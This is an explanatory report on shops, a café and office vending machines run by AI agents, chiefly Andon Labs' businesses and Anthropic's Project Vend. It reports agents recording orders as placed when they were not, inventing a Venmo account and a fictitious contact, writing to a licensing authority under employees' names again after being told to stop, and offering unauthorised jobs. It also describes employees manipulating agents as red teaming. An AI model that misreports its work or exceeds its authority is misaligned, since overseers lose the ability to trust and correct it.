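# Shops, cafés and vending machines run by AI agents

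## What is an AI-run business, and who has opened one?

An AI-run business is a physical business, such as a shop, café or vending machine, that serves real customers for real money. A language model makes the operating decisions, and people do the physical work. The operating decisions are those a shop manager would normally make: what to stock, what to charge, which suppliers to use, when to open and whom to hire. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT are among the best-known families of language models.

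Most of the known examples come from Andon Labs, a startup of about ten people in San Francisco. It began in early 2025 with vending machines in offices, and in April 2026 it opened a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The first office machine lost money before it became profitable. The boutique and the café were still losing money when journalists last reported on them, in September and November 2026.

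### What the AI decides and what people do

The vending machines show most clearly how agents and people divide the work. In its *Safety Report* (2025), Andon Labs wrote that its agents "make all business decisions", including what to stock, what to charge and which supplier to use. Customers ask for products over Slack, a workplace chat program. If an agent asks for help with ordering or restocking, Andon Labs' staff may do it for a fee, which they charge to the business.

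A shop with staff and a street entrance requires many more decisions. AP reported in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) that the café's agent arranged electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. The baristas make and serve the coffee. The boutique's agent can also dismiss workers, as Stan reported in August in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, a first-person account narrated by the agent, lists consignment deals, relationships with local artists and a book club among the results of the first 13 days.

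People still hold a good deal of power in these businesses. Andon Labs signed the boutique's lease and, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, obtained its permits. It formally employs the boutique's workers and guarantees their pay. It chooses the model, writes the instructions and sets the budget. It can also block an agent's actions. A vending agent once drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer who was pretending to have a million dollars, and a human reviewer stopped the message.

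Lukas Petersson, the company's chief executive, says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers". Lichtenberg (2026) reported the phrase from a business conference in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. The claim is fair for routine choices but goes too far for the whole business, and the company's own 2025 report mentions "regular intervention" by its team.

Checkout-free shops resemble AI-run businesses in that cameras and sensors register what a customer takes and charge for it, but human managers still choose the goods and set the prices. Most shop automation also leaves the decisions to people. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI robots are roaming L.A. grocery store aisles* (2026), described Tally, a six-foot robot that scans supermarket shelves for missing or misplaced products and alerts employees, who then deal with them. Tally's maker says that customers have contracted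 for more than 3,000 of these robots worldwide. AI-run businesses are far fewer, numbering in the single digits or low tens.

The other related kind of business is the online "autonomous company". Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* listing advertises a platform on which a single prompt creates a company that an agent then runs for revenue "with no human intervention". Such a company can exist entirely in software, whereas a café has to deal with a landlord, food that spoils and labour inspectors, and much of its work can't be done by software. Petersson joked to Lichtenberg, "There's no API for a coffee maker". (An API lets one program operate another.) He also said that agents do better with simpler operations, and that vending machines remain among their best businesses.

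### The basic vocabulary

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. To run a shop, it has to become an agent, which is a language model that software runs in a loop, with a goal and a set of tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Suppose a customer writes in the chat that the office vending machine should carry a certain drink. The software sends the model this message, its instructions and a list of available tools. The model may respond with a tool call, which is a request, written in a fixed format, to run a program that, for example, searches the web for a wholesaler, sends an email or changes a price. The software runs the program and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the software stops it.

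Scaffolding is the software around the model: the instructions, tools, memory, schedules and checks. Andon Labs' vending agents, for instance, have a note-taking system and receive a daily message prompting them to reflect on their goals and actions. The café's agent works in cycles of roughly 30 minutes and is dormant in between, so it is usually inactive when a customer walks in, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). Some setups divide the work among several agents. Lichtenberg described a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. A failure in one of these shops may therefore come from the scaffolding as easily as from the model, and a new model in the same shop may perform quite differently.

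A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time. A business that runs for months produces more text than fits, so the agent loses access to older messages unless the scaffolding stores them for lookup. Andon Labs says this is one reason its vending agents sometimes gave customers false information about their special orders. In other cases, the agent had a tool for checking the claim but did not use it.

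A trace is the stored record of what an agent read, wrote and did, including any written reasoning. It is the researchers' main evidence when something goes wrong. Token cost is the price of running the model. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word, for the text that a model reads and writes. This can be a serious expense for a small shop. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café's token costs match or exceed its revenue on many days.

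### Andon Labs

The company dates from 2023. A profile by AI Engineer, which organises conferences for software developers, gives its original name as Vectorview and its original founders as Petersson and Emil Fröberg. Axel Backlund joined as a co-founder in 2024. Fröberg has stepped down as chief executive but remains a shareholder. Petersson is now chief executive and Backlund is chief technology officer. Press accounts usually leave Fröberg out. The news site Observer, for example, describes Petersson and Backlund as the two founders and as friends since high school in Sweden. Petersson studied AI at ETH Zürich and spent time at Google and Disney Research. Backlund studied at KTH in Stockholm and EPFL in Lausanne, then worked as a data engineer at the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey.

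Andon Labs went through the winter 2024 round of Y Combinator, a programme that invests in very young companies. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page lists a team of ten.

The company specialises in testing what AI systems can do and where they go wrong. In 2024 Petersson and Backlund presented research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which showed among other things that OpenAI's GPT-4o could generate deepfake audio autonomously. The company then built Vending-Bench, which measures how well a model runs a simulated vending business over a long period. According to AP, it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it tests the products of companies it also works with.

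How much it earns from this is unclear. Its vending machines and shops can hardly support the company. By August 2025 all the machines together had made a little over $14,000 in sales, before costs, and the two shops that followed lose money. Its money more likely comes from work for the AI laboratories and from investors. It may also be looking for another source of income, since in September 2026 it announced that it was opening up its platform, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) noted.

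The founders do not present the shops as a retail venture, and in a blog post about the boutique they denied any plan for a chain. They wrote that "this future is coming regardless" and that they would rather run such businesses first, while monitoring every interaction and measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. This is why they give the agents freedom. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as having handed the boutique's premises to the agent to "do whatever it wanted with it".

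The usual safeguard for an AI agent is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. Andon Labs calls this kind of safety "a mirage" in its Y Combinator profile. It argues that AI systems will eventually run organisations without such approvals, so safety will have to come from alignment, meaning that the systems pursue the goals their operators intend, and from technical controls around them. The company also holds that researchers need data from real deployments to develop either. On this view, a small business that goes wrong in public is a low-stakes way to find faults before they can do widespread harm.

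The weakest part of the argument is the word "regardless", which is a forecast that Andon Labs is itself working to fulfill. Petersson said on a podcast that the company's vision is "to automate everything, every part of the organization". On its Y Combinator recruiting page, the company tells applicants that it builds "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop". If customers, courts or regulators insist on human managers, some of these experiments will have prepared for a situation that never occurred.

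Still, early observation is worthwhile even if the forecast is only partly right, because some firms will try this and it is worth running a few small shops to learn how it goes. A more practical problem is that Andon Labs designs and runs the experiments and supplies much of the evidence about them. It has an interest in the agents looking capable and the risks looking serious. Backlund told Observer that focusing only on failures hides the fact that the agents "are actually quite capable". He may be right, but this report gives more weight to independent visits and published accounts than to the company's impressions.

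### The businesses so far

The first machine was in Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, as part of a trial called Project Vend. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, used six models and served more than 500 people. Anthropic's New York and London offices also got the system, and *What happens when AI runs a store*, in the newsletter Sources, mentions machines at OpenAI and xAI. Another machine went to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where it gave away a PlayStation, according to Accounting Today.

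Assessments of the machines became much more favourable within ten months. In August 2025 Andon Labs judged its agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves" and reported that none had made a meaningful profit. By spring 2026 Observer described the Anthropic business as profitable, and in June Petersson told Lichtenberg that he did not think humans could do much better. Models improved greatly over that period, so both judgements may have been right when they were made, though Petersson gave no figures.

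In late April 2026 Business Today called the boutique "reportedly profitable", but Observer reported the same month that the agent itself estimated monthly costs at roughly twice its revenue. Later coverage supports Observer. In September, Slashdot linked to a reporter's account of a visit under a headline about absent customers and fast losses. AP identified the café's first model as Gemini. In November, the Vietnamese news site Kenh14 reported in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) that Andon Labs had since moved the agent to a newer OpenAI model. Kenh14 also dates the start of the experiment to June, two months too late, so its report of the model change is somewhat doubtful.

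| Business | Start | Model | Starting money | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office vending machines, first at Anthropic in San Francisco | Early 2025 | Several, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | No overall figure | Anthropic's machine running in spring 2026, according to Sources |
| Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | $100,000, plus a three-year lease at $7,500 a month | Open and losing money in September 2026 |
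| Andon Café, Stockholm | 18 April 2026 | Gemini at opening; a newer OpenAI model by November, according to Kenh14 | Just over $21,000 | Open on 12 November 2026, unprofitable, with fewer than 10 purchases on most days, according to Tuutti |

It is unclear whether the boutique was still trading in December 2026. Backlund said in the spring that he hoped to keep its agent running for the full three-year lease and to try new models as they came out.

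### Other operators

Andon Labs seems to be almost the only company to have put a language model in charge of a walk-in business. This is tentative, because a small trial in one shop or office could easily go unreported. Anthropic was a partner and host for the vending experiments, and the Wall Street Journal was a host, but Andon Labs supplied the system in both places.

The closest case elsewhere is Wonder, an American restaurant company run by the entrepreneur Marc Lore. *Склад тоже автоматизирован, как и вок, печь и фритюр*, a column by the journalist Lubnina in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes its system, Wonder Create. A person supplies a concept for a restaurant, such as quick Mexican food for young cyclists, and the AI devises the name, branding, prices and recipes. The "virtual restaurant" then opens at once in all of Wonder's nearly 140 kitchens. The AI therefore has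 real influence over what a physical business sells and at what price, on a much larger scale than in a single café. But a person starts each restaurant, and Lubnina does not describe the AI as hiring staff, choosing suppliers or managing the accounts from month to month, which is the part of the job that Andon Labs set out to test.

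## How does a language model run a shop from day to day?

Choosing suppliers and keeping accounts for months takes thousands of small steps, and software has to prompt the model for each one. Andon Labs uses much the same software, called scaffolding, in all its businesses. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Petersson said that basically the same agent runs the vending machines, the boutique and the café. He must have meant the scaffolding, since the models differ. The instructions, tools and people involved also differ from business to business.

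### The working cycle

A message or a timer starts the agent's loop. The software first assembles the text the model will read, including the standing instructions, the recent history and whatever has just come in. The model then makes tool calls, perhaps to open the inbox or look up a note, until it has nothing more to do. If all goes well, it records any unfinished work before it stops.

The café's agent mostly runs on a timer. Every half hour, according to Business Today, it reviews its tasks, answers email and makes decisions. That is often enough for dealing with suppliers but slow for customers in the café. One visitor, who had walked past the entrance twice, emailed the agent about the poor signage and had no answer by the time he left. Customers can also call the agent from a telephone on the wall, presumably without waiting for the next cycle.

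The standing instructions can be very short. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company's first report on its office shop, includes an eight-line excerpt. These lines told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also gave the capacity of the machine (about 10 products per slot) and of the storeroom (about 30 of each product). The café's agent started with even shorter instructions, according to *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*. Andon Labs told it to try to run the place profitably, to be friendly and easygoing, and to work out the details itself but ask for new tools if it needed them.

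The model has to fill gaps in its knowledge of the shop from its training and from what people tell it. In its first week of buying stock, one agent ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove, which a human manager would have noticed on seeing the kitchen. The agent then proposed cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026).

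### The tools

The first office shop had tools for web search, email, notes, Slack and pricing. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December follow-up to the first report, describes how the shop later got a browser, customer records and several smaller tools. For the boutique, blooloop lists a company credit card, a phone number and access to security camera footage. The agent's own post, *On Running a Real Business*, also lists a bank account, sales data, the website and staff scheduling.

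| Tool | What the agent can do with it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Find products and suppliers | All the businesses |
| Web browser | Read prices and delivery times on a seller's own site | Office shops, second phase |
| Email | Write to suppliers, authorities and the people who do the physical work | All the businesses, but simulated in the first office shop |
| Slack | Take customers' requests, message staff, exchange messages with other agents | Offices, boutique and café |
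| Phone | Interview applicants, answer customers and reporters | Boutique and café |
| Price control | Change the price at the self-checkout | Office shops |
| Inventory records | See what is in stock and, since the second phase, what it cost | Office shops |
| Customer records | Look up customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Office shops, second phase |
| Payment links | Collect the money before ordering | Office shops, second phase |
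| Reminders | Bring a task back at a chosen time | Office shops, second phase |
| Bank account and card | Check the balance and pay suppliers | Boutique |
| Security cameras | See the shop floor | Boutique |

Small differences in a tool can matter a lot. In the second phase, the inventory records always showed what the shop had paid for an item, so the agent could avoid selling at a loss without having to remember the cost.

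Tools also break. When a checkout tool stopped working at the boutique, the agent could only report the failure to what its post calls the "Board", apparently its overseers at Andon Labs. The post describes some tools as buggy and others as lacking features.

The café's agent can ask for new tools, but this helps only if it can tell what is missing. The founders told Latent Space that models are very bad at recognizing what tools they need. When models build their own inventory system, they tend to produce something elaborate that they don't need, whereas a person would start with something simple and improve it.

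### Notes and lost rules

The memory system goes back to the company's simulated vending business. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each step, or somewhat over 20,000 words. To make up for this limit, they gave the agent three places to store information:

- a scratchpad for free text
- a key-value store, which files each fact under a label, so that "cola supplier" might bring up an email address
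- a vector database, which turns each note into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the notes whose numbers point in the most similar direction to those of the query, even if the wording differs.

Newer models can take in far more text, but their agents still need notes.

Saving a fact helps an agent remember it only if the agent later looks it up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in those first simulations, wrote a long summary every day, with sales, stock and a comment on whether the day had been good or bad, but never read the summaries back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped it to reason.

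Suppose a barista tells the agent on Monday never to order bread for Sundays, and the agent agrees. At first the message is in the model's context window at every step, but by Thursday newer messages have pushed it out. The agent will then keep to the rule only if it made a note of it, looks the note up before ordering and follows it. Whichever of these steps fails, the staff see only that the agent broke the rule.

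Two incidents at the café fit this pattern, though the published accounts don't establish a cause for either. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported that the agent does not remember a barista's holiday requests. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that it also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, and did so again under a different employee's name after the company told it to stop. It may have lost the instruction, or read it too narrowly as a ban on using one person's name.

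Lost memory can't explain every failure. In the simulation, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when the context window filled and when a run went wrong.

An important rule is safer in the standing instructions, which the software sends to the model every time. Anthropic did something like this in the second phase, when it prompted the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. The company counts this among its most effective changes and compares it to the checklists of a bureaucracy. Limiting the agent's tools enforces a rule more firmly still, because an agent with no way to pay can't buy anything without permission, even if it forgets that it needs it.

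### Several agents in one shop

A single agent ran the first office shop, which became a problem when many customers wrote at once. With ten Slack conversations open, the model had to switch between ten sets of products, suppliers and prices in one running history. Andon Labs split the agent into parallel branches that each follow one conversation, so most of what a branch reads concerns the current order. The branches share some memory, and to customers they still seem like one shopkeeper.

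The company also gave different jobs to different agents. Anthropic's shop added a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets for the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week. At first, the CEO agent did little to improve discipline. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, and had its own tools to place a customer's image on a product. By mid-2026, the founders said, the CEO agent was running new projects such as a "mystery box" while Claudius handled daily requests.

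Phone calls probably need a separate component as well, because a caller won't wait half an hour for the next cycle. The boutique's agent writes that it reaches its phone system "through Wren", but doesn't explain whether Wren is another agent or a piece of software. When reporters from Sherwood News rang the boutique's agent for an interview, they spoke to a voice interface.

Each agent knows about the others' work only from shared records and messages, and a message can arrive too late. Backlund described a case at Anthropic in which one of the two agents, Seymour Cash, told the other, Claudius, not to buy an item because Seymour Cash would buy it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and did not read the message until it had paid, so its report that the order was done appeared directly below the instruction.

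A team of agents may also struggle with a rush of requests. Before a business conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at Fortune send requests to an agent buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg reported that, under dozens of simultaneous requests, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

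### What the agent hands to people

An agent can get physical work done only by asking for it in words. In the first office shop, the agent wrote to Andon Labs, which charged by the hour for physical work and answered questions for free. In the earlier simulation, the main agent gave written instructions to a second AI agent, which had tools for filling the machine, collecting cash and setting prices. The main agent could then ask what the second had done. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually asked, while other models tended not to. Checking work is also difficult when humans do it, because the agent can learn that a shelf is full only from a person or a record.

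People also did some of the office work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) mentions that its staff paid refunds manually, so customers waited when the team was slow to respond.

The boutique's agent decides more by itself. According to its own post, in one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals, and changes to the staff schedule, all without prior human approval. The post was a reply to sceptics who had asked for logs, but it didn't include any.

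### From a simulated wholesaler to real ones

Vending-Bench simulated both the suppliers and the customers. The agent searched the web for real wholesalers and wrote to their real email addresses, but the emails never left the simulation. The software looked up information about each company and had GPT-4o write a plausible reply, which the agent received the next simulated day. To place an order, the agent had to state the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods appeared in its storeroom a few days later.

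The first office shop reused this code almost unchanged. The founders replaced the simulated sales with real customers and had a working version in about three days. The fridge, the snacks and the customers' money were real, but the supply side was still partly staged. The agent's email tool could not send real mail. When the agent wrote to a wholesaler, Andon Labs read the message and acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent. The agent had also been told that it was emailing customers, when it was actually messaging them on Slack.

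This arrangement was convenient and fairly safe, since a badly judged email could not reach anyone outside the experiment. It also left out much of what makes purchasing hard. The shop's only wholesaler wanted the experiment to work, so it was never going to ignore the shop's emails, as an ordinary wholesaler might ignore an unknown customer's.

The later businesses removed these protections one by one. By August 2025 outgoing email could reach real people, and a human reviewer had to stop the agent's email to MIT. In the second phase at Anthropic, the agent could browse sellers' websites but still could not pay. The founders say that by mid-2026 the office agents could buy from Amazon themselves through "computer use", in which the model operates a website by clicking and typing as a person would.

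The boutique's agent has a real payment card and deals with real vendors, some of whom stop answering. PC Gamer reported that the café's agent arranged contracts with bakeries, then sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes ordered none, leaving the café without sandwiches. It also sent emails under colleagues' names to a real licensing authority.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose an office employee asks the shop for a bag of Dutch salt liquorice, which it doesn't stock. The shop works as Anthropic's did in late 2025, with payment links and a human who approves each purchase. The order and dollar amounts are illustrative, except where a business is named.

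An employee's Slack message starts a branch of the agent, which reads the request and the sender's name. The name can mislead the agent. An early version of Andon Labs' software showed it only display names, and people who copied an employee's profile got it to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received a laptop, because a human still had to make the purchase.

**Research and supplier price.** The agent searches for sellers, opens their sites in the browser and finds a bag for $14 with $9 for shipping. Receiving and shelving the parcel adds $5 in labour, which brings the total cost to $28. The agent may misread a pack size or miss the shipping charge. It may also skip the research, as Claudius did in the first phase when it quoted prices for metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

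**Margin.** The shop wants to keep 30% of the selling price, so the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin, or $28 ÷ 0.70 = $40. If the agent adds 30% to the cost instead, the price is $36.40 and the margin is only 23%. If it starts from the $14 on the seller's page and leaves out the other costs, the price is $20 and the shop loses $8 on the bag.

The agent quotes the customer $40 for the liquorice, with delivery in eight days. It may promise a date it hasn't checked, or the customer may talk it into a discount. A 25% discount, which Anthropic's first shop gave the company's employees, cuts the price to $30 and the profit from $12 to $2.

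**Payment.** Once the customer accepts, the agent creates a payment link and waits for the money before ordering. Claudius had no such links in the first phase, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

**Purchase.** The agent passes the product, quantity and delivery address to a person, who places the order. The person is more likely to catch a laptop priced at $5 than the wrong flavour of liquorice, because they may see only what the agent has written and not what the customer asked for. The agent then records the order as placed. If it does so too early, as it did with some of the Fortune orders, every later step relies on a false record.

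**Delivery.** When the liquorice arrives eight days later, the conversation about it may have dropped out of the context window. The agent can still recover the order from a reminder if it set one and wrote down who the liquorice is for. In one of the simulated runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed that its goods had arrived before they had and told its sub-agent to stock products that weren't there, and the business never recovered.

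**Shelving and sale.** A worker unpacks the liquorice, puts it in the machine and tells the agent, which updates the inventory and lets the customer know. The customer has already paid for this bag. If the agent had ordered three to spread the cost of shipping, it would now set a self-checkout price for the other two and learn of each sale from the payment records. If somebody takes a bag without paying, the agent's records will show it as in stock until a person checks the machine.

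## What happened when Claude ran Anthropic's office shop?

Andon Labs first served real customers in early 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. The company was already testing models for Anthropic, and its founders wanted to repeat their simulated vending business with a real fridge. Petersson told Latent Space that vandals would probably have wrecked a machine in a public place, so the founders asked Anthropic for space in its San Francisco office. Anthropic wanted to know how close Claude was to working for days or weeks without help, which would make it much more valuable to businesses.

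The first version of the shop lost money. A later one, with newer models, better tools and two more agents, mostly stopped losing money but still relied on people to help when things went wrong.

### The first shop

The shop was a small fridge with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran the shop for about a month. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit and said it could sell more unusual things than office snacks.

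Claudius tried to get almost anything that anyone asked for, and special orders over Slack came to dominate the experiment. These orders made the job harder, because each could involve a new supplier and a new price. The founders had expected Claudius to behave like a careful snack buyer, ordering more of what sold and occasionally trying something new. If a customer asked for a product, they thought it might wait until five other people wanted it too.

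Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also took a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders, which it advertised as a "Custom Concierge" service. Anthropic's staff tried from the start to make it misbehave, but it refused orders for dangerous goods. According to Lewis-Kraus's February 2026 New Yorker article, *What Is Claude?*, these included methamphetamine and medieval weapons.

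Claudius was much worse at pricing. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up a profit of as much as $85. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to the shop.

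Claudius's most expensive mistake was selling cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, for less than it had paid. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and soon many others wanted one. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then bought a large number. Lewis-Kraus reports that these sales cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April.

Customers also persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes, and other people then used the codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic's staff 25% off when they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but offered them again within days. It may have forgotten the plan, or customers may have persuaded it again. Anthropic lists learning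 and memory among the main difficulties of this phase.

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up, which added to the shop's cash-flow problems. When Lewis-Kraus visited in May, the fridge contained Japanese cider and a bag of rotting potatoes.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It also argued that better instructions and easier-to-use tools could fix many of the failures, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". Anthropic tested part of that forecast in the second phase.

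### The agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, during the first phase, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

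Lewis-Kraus reports that after several customers complained about missing orders, Claudius wrote to Andon Labs' management about the "unprofessional language and tone" of one of its workers. Claudius said it had also phoned the main office. Backlund replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call, since the company had no main office.

The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

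The date, 1 April, seems to have given Claudius a way to end the episode. Its notes described a meeting where the security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius had invented both the meeting and the joke. It gave this explanation to the baffled employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. The set-up gave Claudius false information about its email and its wholesaler, which may have contributed. But Claudius had the same false information on other days, so this can't be the whole explanation.

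Claudius's claim to be human attracted the most attention, but its threat against Andon Labs is probably more worrying for a business. Claudius was prepared to drop the only people who could restock its fridge because of a conversation that never took place.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic reported on the second phase in December 2025. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had new tools, such as a browser and payment links, and had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. It added a second machine in San Francisco, and it opened shops in New York and London because employees in other offices felt left out.

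The checks led Claudius to quote higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic acknowledged that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items, so The Decoder's summary that the shop was now profitable is a little stronger than Anthropic's own account. The improvement seems to have come fairly late, since Andon Labs wrote at the end of August that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit.

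It is hard to say which change helped most because Anthropic and Andon Labs kept introducing new models, tools and instructions over the same period. The forced checks probably helped, since Claudius had lost money on the tungsten cubes by quoting prices before it knew the cost.

Anthropic notes that its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from customers pushing less hard, and the published results don't show how much.

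### A manager and a merchandise designer

The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, was supposed to make Claudius stricter. Andon Labs firmly instructed Seymour Cash to put profit first, and Claudius had to report to it in a separate Slack channel.

In one message, the CEO agent said that all financial decisions needed its approval and banned margins below 50%. It also praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75 and set a target of $15,000 for the quarter, of which the shop had so far taken $2,649.20. It put the remainder at $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

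Anthropic compared how generous the shop was before and after the CEO agent arrived:

| Form of generosity | Change after Seymour Cash arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The changes in the first two rows look disciplined, but those in the last two may have cancelled much of the benefit, because a discount gives up part of the price and a refund gives up all of it. Suppose the shop sells items for $40 each, and at first gives ten customers 25% off and one customer a refund. The discounts cost $100 and the refund $40, for a total of $140. After the changes in the table, two discounts cost $20 and three refunds $120, so the total is still $140, not counting the extra store credit.

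These amounts are illustrative. Anthropic reported proportions without the underlying sums, and some of the refunds may have been for orders that really had gone wrong. Its figures on individual decisions are clearer. Seymour Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started to make money despite having Seymour Cash as CEO.

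The founders told Latent Space that Seymour Cash would usually begin by insisting on the margin. Claudius would reply that the customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents agreed on whatever they were discussing.

Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so the manager tended to miss many of the same mistakes as the employee. Seymour Cash also seems to have learned about many customers through Claudius's descriptions, which gave it little reason to decide differently. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that it had never seen its operations agents overrule their CEO, so disobedience was apparently not the problem.

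Petersson's more speculative explanation is that training has made both agents helpful assistants "deep down", regardless of their instructions. When they write to each other for hours, their context windows fill up with each other's messages, and outside news influences them less. The founders sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night. In one exchange, which lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes by the agents' own count, they congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence". These conversations used up tokens and produced no sales. Firmer instructions later helped to curb them.

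Clothius, the merchandise agent, was more successful. Its most popular product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball, and many of its products made a decent profit. It even made money on some kinds of tungsten cube, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself. Clothius still made odd decisions, such as selling hats with the shop's name on them very cheaply. Anthropic is not sure why it did this.

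Anthropic gives much of the credit to a clear division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Clothius's design tools also let the shop sell new things, so Clothius could bring in money even if its judgement was no better than Claudius's. Seymour Cash could help only by making better decisions than Claudius, which it mostly failed to do.

### Onions, a security guard and an election

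Claudius got better at ordinary sales but not much better at recognising deals it should refuse. An engineer once asked it to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it fell, the engineer would pay the shop.

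This is a futures contract, a bet on a later price. American law has banned onion futures since 1958. The agents had looked up onion wholesalers, but neither mentioned the law. Another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

Claudius also reacted badly when an employee said that several people had taken things from the fridge without paying. It proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way of knowing who they were. It then offered the employee $10 an hour to become its security officer. Someone else pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius replied that the CEO would have had to approve the job anyway.

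The CEO had come into office after a confused election. Claudius organised a vote on what to call the new agent and accepted claims about the results without evidence. Petersson recalls that one customer persuaded Claudius that every Apple employee had backed his suggestion, which added 164,000 votes. Claudius later lost track of what the vote was for and announced that a human employee had been elected CEO. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to retake control. In Petersson's version, the new CEO resigned the next day.

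None of these mistakes did much harm, because people noticed them in time. Some of those people were customers who happened to be reading the conversation and knew something the agents had missed. An ordinary shop could not count on such customers. Anthropic says the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", and a person also had to make every purchase, so the better results of late 2025 came from a business that people were partly running.

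### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic describes its employees' tricks as useful red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. By late 2025 the novelty had worn off and employees were doing it less, so the company looked for new testers. In mid-November it offered the Wall Street Journal a machine for its newsroom.

The journalist Joanna Stern described the test in an article that To Vima republished. The machine had no sensors or locks, and customers paid on trust. Stern stocked it herself and recorded its contents. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* adds that the agent started with $1,000 and could make single purchases of up to $80 on its own. The test lasted three weeks and covered the set-ups from both phases.

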